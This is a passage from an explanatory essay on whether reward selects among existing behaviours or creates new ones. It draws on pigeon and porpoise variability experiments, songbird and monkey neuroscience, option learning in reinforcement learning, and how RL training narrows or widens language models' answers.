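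Features learned by predicting the world also tend to be easier to reuse. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a learner that predicts how its surroundings will change can use the same knowledge for new plans, while a policy learned directly from reward depends more on the particular reward. If someone moved the food in a familiar maze, a rat that knew the layout would need to learn only the new location. The Sokoban network falls between these two cases, because it learned part of a model without a separate prediction task.

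### What reward changes inside a language model

A base model has learned an enormous number of features from predicting text, so there is much less need for reward to build new ones. To find out what reward changes, researchers break a model's activations down into simpler features, each active only some of the time. They can make one shared list of features for several models and see which features belong mainly to one of them.

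*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used this method to compare Qwen base models with versions trained on worked examples and versions trained by reinforcement learning. Training on examples produced many features specific to the trained model. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer, and mostly changed the strength of features shared with the base model. This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that distillation extended the range of problems a model could solve, while reward did not.

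*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested whether such changes in strength affect the answers. Adjusting the relevant features in the base model, without retraining it, recovered about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. As with the borrowed tokens, the base model could achieve most of the gain once something else had identified what to change. Here, reinforcement learning had identified which features to strengthen.

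The remaining 20% might come from new features or from adjustments that were too crude. A fixed list of features can also hide a new one, because it describes every change in terms of features already on the list.

One possible counterexample comes from *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), which compares a small Qwen model with a version trained through rewards to call software tools in the correct format. A single feature found only in the trained model was enough to produce the largest effect on tool use that the researchers could get.

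This feature may be new, but the method makes it difficult to be sure. It reserves part of the feature list exclusively for each model in advance, so the trained model was bound to have some features of its own. One of them might be a stronger or slightly altered form of something in the base model. Even if this feature is new, it could turn on a skill the base model already had.

The strongest evidence that reward creates features comes from networks that start with random weights. In language models, current evidence suggests that reward mostly changes how strongly the model uses features it learned in pretraining.

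### Choosing among options

Besides new features, a learner might gain new options. In the formal definition by Sutton, Precup and Singh, an option consists of three things:

- I, the set of situations in which the option can start
- π, the policy that the learner follows while the option is running
- β, the probability of stopping in each situation it reaches

For an office robot, the option "go to the kitchen" might start anywhere on the same floor. The option's policy picks each step towards the kitchen, and its probability of stopping is 1 in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. The robot chooses an option, follows it until it stops, and then chooses another.

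If someone supplies the options, the robot can learn the value of each one. Suppose it starts option o in situation s, takes k steps, collects a total reward of R, and stops in situation s′. It then updates its estimate of the option's value, Q, as follows:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [R + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here α is the step size, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum is the value of the best option available in s′. Suppose the robot's value for going to the kitchen is 2. It gets there in five steps with no reward on the way, and its best option in the kitchen has a value of 10. If γ is 0.9, that value of 10 is discounted to about 5.9 at the start of the trip. With a step size of 0.5, the value of going to the kitchen rises from 2 to about 4.

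The update changes the values of options on the robot's list but never adds new ones. If nobody supplied "go to the lift", the robot can't learn to choose it as a single option, however valuable reaching the lift might be, though it may still get there one step at a time. Ordinary value learning is therefore selection in the sense of the opening example, where the trainer could reward only A, B or C.

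### Learning options from reward alone

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), by Bacon, Harb and Precup, describes a method for learning the options themselves. Each option has a policy and a stopping rule with adjustable parameters, and neither needs to be useful at first. As the learner collects rewards, a policy gradient makes good actions more likely within the option that is running, and a second gradient adjusts when the option stops.

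The update to the stopping rule makes stopping less likely in situations where continuing the current option is worth more than choosing again, and more likely where it is worth less. No one has to specify a destination for the option, such as a doorway or a kitchen.

The designer still sets the number of options in advance, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) notes, and the original method assumes that every option can start anywhere. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) describes a version that can in effect learn different starting places for different options. In both versions, the number of options is fixed, but reward helps to determine their contents, which can be quite new.

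Options trained only to increase reward tend to disappear. The basic reason, given in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017), is that a learner can solve the same tasks perfectly well with single steps. For example, it gets the same reward for reaching the kitchen whether it uses one option or twenty separate choices.

The stopping rule makes this worse. Suppose the robot is halfway to the kitchen and estimates that carrying on is worth 4.0 and its best alternative is worth 4.1. The difference may be just an error in the estimates, but the update still makes stopping more likely. If the robot always picks the best option when it chooses again, carrying on can never be worth more than choosing again, so the update can make stopping more likely but never less likely. Eventually an option may last only one step. Alternatively, one option may learn the whole task, leaving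 the others useless.

One remedy is to penalise the learner for switching options. This penalty, called a deliberation cost, is the margin by which another option must be better before it replaces the current one. With a margin of 0.5, the alternative worth 4.1 no longer makes the robot stop, but one worth 5 still would. The method now favours longer options because the designer added a penalty that wasn't part of the original reward.

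### Where a learner's subgoals come from

Another approach is to give each option its own reward. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes option discovery as getting a program to construct its own options, and treats rewards for particular options as one common way to do this. If the robot gets an extra reward for reaching a doorway, it can learn a policy for going there and stop when it arrives. It can then use that option for any task on the other side of the door.

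Either a person must choose the doorway as a subgoal, or a program must search for places that might be useful. In 2001 Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto proposed searching for places that appeared on successful paths but not on unsuccessful ones. In a building with two rooms, every successful trip to the other room passes through the door, so the door stands out. The original reward helps to create this subgoal, because it determines which paths count as successful. But the learner must already have succeeded a few times, and its designers must supply the rule for picking subgoals.

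A program can also learn the extra reward. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) derives a gradient method for adjusting an additional reward while the policy is learning from rewards. The designer then doesn't need to know in advance that doorways are useful. In this arrangement, reward changes both the learner's behaviour and what the learner will be rewarded for later.

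Options can also share parameters. A single network can replace the separate policies if it receives a label for the option it should carry out. If the labels are locations, training the robot to go to some parts of a room may also teach it to go to others. As in the example with the lever and the light, a reward for one behaviour can produce another that the learner has never tried, so the robot could gain a usable option that no reward had directly strengthened.

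Sometimes the task itself makes longer units worthwhile. In the invented language, the length limit had the same effect as a deliberation cost, and the model learned its shortcuts without a separate reward for them.

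## Can reward shape the source of variation?

Suppose a trainer rewards the learner in the opening example for doing whichever of A, B and C it has done least often lately. The learner may end up doing each about a third of the time, but it will still never do D. The reward has only adjusted how often the source of variation produces each action. If the learner also began to try B followed by C, or to do A in new ways, the reward would have changed what that source produces, and later rewards could select from more behaviours.

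If reward only selects, variation must come from a source that works independently of reward, which is why Staddon and Simmelhag gave variation its own principles. The more reward affects what a learner tries next, the harder it is to separate variation from selection.

### Pigeons that earn food by varying

In *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People*, Neuringer describes an experiment that he and Suzanne Page published in 1985. A pigeon pecked eight times per trial, choosing a left or right key each time, so it could produce 256 different patterns. Under the strictest rule, it got food only if its pattern differed from each of its last 50. The pigeons came to peck almost at random. Random pecking would satisfy the rule about 82% of the time. A bird could have earned food every time by repeating a fixed sequence of 51 patterns, but that would take a remarkable memory.

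Animals often vary their behaviour when food stops coming, and these birds missed a meal whenever they repeated a recent pattern. To check whether the missed meals explained the variety, Page and Neuringer used a yoked control, in which each bird received the same sequence of food and no food as before, regardless of what it pecked. Variety dropped sharply, and the birds drifted towards easy patterns such as eight pecks on the same key.

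Barry Schwartz had earlier tried and failed to get pigeons to vary their pecking by rewarding variety, and he concluded that reward makes behaviour repetitive. But he had also required exactly four pecks on each of two keys. Only 70 of the 256 possible eight-peck patterns meet that requirement, so a bird that pecked at random would seldom have eaten. When Page and Neuringer removed the requirement, the birds varied. They also taught pigeons to repeat one pattern under blue lights and to vary their patterns under red ones. When they swapped the colours, the birds came to vary under blue and repeat under red.

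People can also learn to respond more randomly. Neuringer asked students to type 1s and 0s at random, and for the first 6,000 responses their sequences were easy to tell from random ones. He then gave them feedback from one statistical test of randomness and added more tests as they improved. By the end, their sequences passed all ten tests.

Neuringer concludes that reward can raise or lower variability, just as it can raise or lower the force or speed of a response. According to *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* (Nergaard and Holth, 2020), he supposes that animals are born with a generator of variability. If so, the reward increased the variation produced by a generator that the pigeons already had.

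Nergaard and Holth doubt that the birds learned to vary. They think that rewarding and not rewarding particular responses is enough to explain the results. Suppose a bird gets food for one pattern of pecks and so repeats it. The repetition brings no food, so that pattern weakens, while a pattern the bird hasn't used for a while now brings food and grows stronger. Because the rule keeps favouring rare patterns over common ones, the bird's pecking becomes varied without the bird learning to vary. Nergaard and Holth compare this to rewarding an animal for a faster heartbeat, when its heart may speed up only because it has learned to move about more.

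They also point out a weakness in the yoked control. A yoked bird can peck the same pattern every time and still get food on many trials, so it never learns that any one pattern has stopped working. The control matches the amount and timing of the food but removes the process that Nergaard and Holth think is responsible.

Some of the evidence is hard for either side to explain. In one experiment, pigeons had to produce four-peck patterns that differed from their last two. When they could peck freely, fewer than 32% of their patterns met the rule, but with a two-second pause after every peck, about 75% did. Delays normally make it harder to learn from reward. According to Neuringer, the pauses help the birds forget what they have just done, which makes it easier to be random. But Doughty and colleagues (2015, abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *Reinforced behavioral variability*) encouraged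 pigeons to remember their past behaviour and found that they varied just as much.

Doughty and colleagues also compared a rule that required unusual patterns with one that only required the bird to change keys within a pattern. The first rule produced considerably more variety, so the birds were not simply learning to switch keys. This doesn't answer Nergaard and Holth, though, because a rule that favours unusual patterns also withholds food from common ones.

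The usual measure of variety doesn't settle the question either. It measures how evenly a bird uses the possible patterns, so a bird that went through all 256 in alphabetical order would get a perfect score despite being completely predictable.

On either account, the reward changed how much the pigeons varied their pecking. They could already peck left and right in any order, and the experimenters could have listed all 256 eight-peck patterns in advance. But if food later depends on a rare pattern, a bird that spreads its pecks over all 256 will find it much sooner than a bird that usually pecks the same key eight times.

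### A porpoise rewarded for new acts

Nobody could list everything a dolphin might do in a pool. In the 1960s, trainers at an oceanarium in Hawaii wanted to show audiences how they began to train a new behaviour, so at each show they rewarded a different act by a rough-toothed dolphin called Malia. One day Malia surprised them by swimming fast, rolling onto her back, lifting her tail out of the water and coasting across the tank. Over the next few weeks she leapt upside down, swam in a corkscrew and drew lines in the silt with her fin.

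Karen Pryor, Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly repeated the procedure with a less experienced animal, Hou, in *The Creative Porpoise* (1969). The trainer blew a whistle during any movement that counted as new, then gave Hou a fish. Early on, when ordinary leaps no longer earned fish, Hou leapt and circled in the same way 25 times in 12.5 minutes. Then she stopped and laid her head on the edge of the pool, and the trainer rewarded that. Pryor and Chase look back on the study in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (2014).

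Hou's behaviour changed suddenly on the 16th day. She became extremely active as soon as the trainer appeared, did 44 flips, and produced three other acts that nobody had seen from her before. The trainers stopped after just over 30 sessions because her movements had become too complicated to tell apart.

Psychologists often cite this as proof that reward can strengthen novelty itself. *The Creative Porpoise Revisited* (Holth, 2012) argues that the original report leaves this in doubt. The trainers planned to reward a new kind of act in every session, but they sometimes had to reward old acts to keep Hou responding. Withholding fish for familiar acts may also have produced much of the variety, as it apparently did when she laid her head on the edge. The experiment had no yoked porpoise that received the same fish regardless of what it did.

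Hou's new acts were also within the normal range for her species. Malia did things that the trainers had never seen any dolphin do, but her behaviour came before the experiment and was the reason for it.

Still, the gradual weakening of one old act after another does not easily explain the sudden change on the 16th day. Hou seems more likely to have worked out what the trainer was rewarding. In a later study, *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins* (2024), twelve bottlenose dolphins earned rewards by responding to a hand gesture with different behaviours of their own choosing, and several invented new ones. The gesture works much like the red light for the pigeons, but the dolphins were not limited to 256 patterns.

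The dolphins are better candidates than the pigeons for a change in the source of variation, but confirming this would require watching untrained dolphins for just as long to see how many of the same acts appeared anyway. A study of budgerigars gives a clearer idea of where such acts come from. When the birds had to make a call that differed from their last three to get food, they altered and recombined calls they already had. One bird instead pecked the wall, which the equipment counted as meeting the requirement.

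### When food produces the behaviour

Reward might also affect variation more directly, by producing behaviour before it selects any. *Rethinking Reinforcement* (Baum, 2012) builds on Evalyn Segal's suggestion that events such as food induce certain activities, which means the activities become more frequent even if the events don't follow them. The pecking of Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons is one example. The animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland saw similar behaviour when they used food to teach pigs and raccoons to handle coins. The pigs began to root at the coins as they would root for food, and the raccoons tried to wash theirs.

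This partly resolves Minsky's circularity. A pigeon has to peck before a trainer can reward pecking, but the food the trainer has already been giving it may induce the first peck. Evolution has determined which behaviour food induces, such as pecking in pigeons and rooting in pigs, so up to this point the reward only draws on behaviour the species already has.

Learning can add to that repertoire. Baum describes an experiment in which Reid rewarded rats and pigeons with food, and students with tokens, for a simple response. He then stopped the rewards for half an hour on each of three days, until the responding disappeared. When he gave the learners a single free piece of food or token, they immediately began responding again. The free reward brought back what earlier rewards had taught them to do, but it could not have strengthened a response because it had not followed one.

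Baum goes further, arguing that psychologists can do without the idea that rewards strengthen behaviour. In his account, making food depend on lever pressing turns pressing into a food-related activity, which food then induces as it does other such activities. He thinks Skinner misread his record of a "superstitious" pigeon that hopped from side to side, because the first hops came after the food, not before it.

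*Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* (López-Tolsa and Pellón, 2025) reports an experiment that contradicts a simple version of this idea, in which food alone produces the behaviour. Hungry rats often drink a great deal of water when food arrives at intervals, even if they aren't thirsty. One group of rats had to lick a water spout 20 times, and a food pellet came 30 seconds later. Each rat in a second, yoked group got pellets at the same moments as a rat in the first group, whether it licked or not. By the end of training, the first group licked about 40 times a minute and the yoked rats about 10.

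The food was the same for both groups, so the difference must come from the link between licking and food. Baum can accept this, because in his account that link makes licking food-related. He would deny only that the food strengthened the licks that came before it.

In Reid's experiment, an old behaviour returned after a success, whereas in Epstein's account of shaping, old behaviours return after a failure. In both cases, past rewards help determine what an animal does when the next reward arrives, but they change only which existing behaviours occur and can then be selected.

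### A circuit that varies a bird's song

Songbirds have a brain area that seems to generate variation in their song. A young zebra finch starts with something like babbling and gradually comes to match an adult's song. One pathway in its brain produces the song, and a small area called LMAN feeds into that pathway from a separate circuit. In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit* (2005), Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee used drugs to silence LMAN briefly. The young birds' songs immediately became much more repetitive, and the variation returned when the drug wore off. Earlier researchers had found that destroying LMAN in young finches stopped their songs from developing, while adults that lost LMAN kept singing the songs they had already learned.

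In *A Basal Ganglia-Forebrain Circuit in the Songbird Biases Motor Output to Avoid Vocal Errors*, Andalman and Fee (2009) found that reward biases the variation this circuit produces, so the circuit is not a neat example of the selectionist's division between random variation and reward. They played a burst of noise whenever the pitch of one note was on the wrong side of a threshold. Over several hours the birds shifted the note's pitch to avoid the noise. When the researchers then silenced LMAN, the pitch immediately moved back towards its earlier value.

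So by then the circuit was both varying the pitch and pushing it in the direction that had worked. Suppose a bird's pitch varies around its average with a standard deviation of 10 hertz, and a note escapes the noise only if it is at least 10 hertz above the starting average. At first, about 16% of the notes escape. If the circuit pushes the pitch up by 10 hertz, half of them do, even though the pitch varies no more than before. Within a day, the main song pathway had taken over the shift, and the circuit could begin pushing from the new pitch.

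This is the clearest case in animals of consequences shaping the source of variation. Campbell would have called the early variation blind, since it did not depend on which pitch would succeed. The later variation is not blind in that sense, because earlier results have shifted it toward pitches that succeeded.

In *Covert Skill Learning in a Cortical-Basal Ganglia Circuit* (2012), Charlesworth, Warren and Brainard trained Bengalese finches in a similar way while blocking the signals from the circuit to the song pathway. The birds' songs did not improve during training, but as soon as the researchers removed the block, the birds sang the note at the better pitch. The circuit had apparently learned from variation that arose elsewhere in the brain. When the researchers silenced LMAN itself during training, the birds learned nothing. Learning therefore needs this circuit, but not simply because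 the circuit supplies the variants.

A change of pitch is also a modest kind of novelty, because the finch's pitch already varied. The same was true of head height in the pigeon that learned to hold its head higher.

### New patterns of activity in the brain

Experiments with monkeys have looked for new patterns in the brain activity that produces a movement. In a brain-computer interface, electrodes in the motor cortex record the activity of many neurons, and a program uses it to move a cursor. The monkey gets a reward for moving the cursor to a target. Because the researchers wrote the program, they know exactly how each pattern of activity would move the cursor.

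In *Neural Constraints on Learning*, Sadtler and colleagues (2014) recorded from roughly 90 neurons or small groups of neurons in a monkey's brain while a program converted their activity into cursor movements. The neurons' activity levels tended to rise and fall together, so about ten numbers could describe most of the activity. The researchers then changed how the program converted activity into movement. The monkey learned to control the cursor within hours if it could do so with its usual combinations of activity, but mostly failed to learn in a single day if it needed combinations outside that range.

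*Learning by Neural Reassociation* (Golub and colleagues, 2018) found that when the monkeys learned quickly, they produced the same set of patterns as before but attached them to different movements. A pattern that used to appear when the target was on the left might now appear when it was at the top. Because they reused old patterns, the monkeys did less well than they could have with slightly different ones. The quick learning was therefore the weakest of the three grades of novelty, a familiar act in an unfamiliar setting.

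The result changed when monkeys had longer to practise. In *New Neural Activity Patterns Emerge with Long-Term Learning*, Oby and colleagues (2019) gave them several days with programs that required neural activity outside the usual range. The monkeys improved and produced patterns they had not produced before. Because the program alone moved the cursor, the researchers could calculate that the new patterns caused the improvement.

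So the range of available variants stayed fixed during an afternoon but grew over a week. An experimenter who stopped after the first day would have found strong evidence for selection from a fixed repertoire. It is much less certain that reward caused the growth, because the monkeys watched the cursor throughout and could see on every attempt how far off they were and in which direction. This feedback is closer to instruction than to the single pass or fail that a language model gets for a whole answer.

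### Paying a program to explore

Designers of learning programs have long rewarded variety on purpose. One method adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

The entropy H is zero when the program always takes the same action, and highest when every action is equally likely. If the program maximises its average reward plus α times H, its best policy makes each action's probability proportional to e^(R(a)/α). Suppose there are two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. The program takes the worse action about 12% of the time when α is 0.5, and about once in 22,000 tries when α is 0.1.

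The bonus keeps rarely chosen actions from disappearing, which helps if one later proves useful. But it spreads probability over actions the designer listed, just as food spread the pigeons' pecks over 256 patterns, so it changes how varied the choices are without adding new actions.

A novelty bonus is more like the porpoise's fish, because it rewards the program for reaching situations it has rarely seen. The bonus is often proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a situation so far. The hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first, so the program has to keep finding new places to earn the same bonus. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare and colleagues (2016) tested a version of this on a video game where scoring any points takes a long series of correct moves. After 50 million frames, a program with the bonus had reached 15 rooms,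 compared with two for a program without it.

The program used the same set of joystick moves throughout, but it learned routes that it would hardly ever have completed by chance. Each new room then gave it a new place to explore from. The designers wrote the rule that rewards novelty, but they did not need to know what was in the rooms.

### Why reward often narrows a language model's answers

In AlphaEvolve, the generator and the selector were separate. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the network that receives the update also produces the next batch of answers, so every reward alters the source of variation. The dispute is about the direction of that change.

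RLVR often reduces variety. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time and by drawing a diagram 30% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 10%. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, so the average reward is 0.9. For a softmax policy, the average update to each method's score is its probability times its advantage of 0.1, which gives 0.06 for algebra and 0.03 for the diagram. Algebra becomes more likely relative to the diagram, although the two methods are equally good, because the model tries it more often. The idealised update that Wu and colleagues analysed would have kept their ratio the same.

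Cui and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. When they did nothing to prevent it, entropy fell steeply at the start of training. The first 200 steps, a twelfth of the total, accounted for 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the improvement in scores. The two were so closely related that a simple formula fitted them:

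score = b − a e^H

Here a and b are constants for a given model and set of problems. As H falls towards zero, the score approaches its maximum, b − a, so the model improves by using up its variety and then stops improving. The formula describes the runs in the study and is not a law about reward, since restricting the updates to a small share of the tokens slowed the loss of variety.

An even simpler remedy is to raise GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can increase in one round. *DAPO* (2025) raised it from 20% to 28%, which lets rare tokens gain probability slightly faster, and did not change the limit on decreases. Entropy no longer collapsed, and the change added two points to the model's score on a competition exam.

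The narrowing can affect correct answers as well as wrong ones. Rath and colleagues measured the share of three-word phrases in a model's correct solutions that were distinct. It was about 0.44 after GRPO and 0.51 after training on the model's own shortest correct answers. The gap was almost as large when they cut all the solutions to the same length. Counting distinct final answers exaggerates the effect, because a model that is right more often has fewer wrong answers to add to the count.

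Reward does not always narrow a model's output. Rath and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues (2026) in which GRPO increased token entropy in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained to reason through distillation. Whether variety rises or falls seems to depend on the starting model, its size and the difficulty of the problems, and nobody has yet separated these causes.

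Raising the temperature makes a model's choices more varied without altering its weights. Yue and colleagues raised it for a trained model until its entropy matched the base model's. This reduced the base model's lead over many attempts but did not remove it, as Rath and colleagues note. A change of setting therefore did not fully reverse the narrowing, because training had changed which answers the model was inclined to try as well as how widely it spread its choices.

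### Rewarding variety in language models

Some recent methods try to prevent the narrowing through the reward itself. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) rewards a model for solving a problem at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the effect of a small improvement in p is multiplied by

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

With eight attempts, this is about 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time, and about 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Training therefore concentrates on rare successes and has little effect on problems the model already solves well. But it doesn't reward variety itself. A model that always used algebra would get the same reward as one that alternated between algebra and diagrams, provided they were right equally often.

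*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) comes closer to what Page and Neuringer did. Its training method multiplies each answer's quality score by a measure of how much the answer differs in meaning from the others in its group. On competition mathematics, models trained this way did better than models trained for quality alone, whether they had one attempt or many. The extra variety seems to have helped the models find better answers during training, and reward could then strengthen those answers.

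This could still be a wider search through what the base model already contained. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoid that doubt by using an invented language, and their model found its shortcuts without any bonus for novelty. The same reward first widened the range of things the model tried, as it found new shortcuts, and then narrowed that range as the model came to reuse them.
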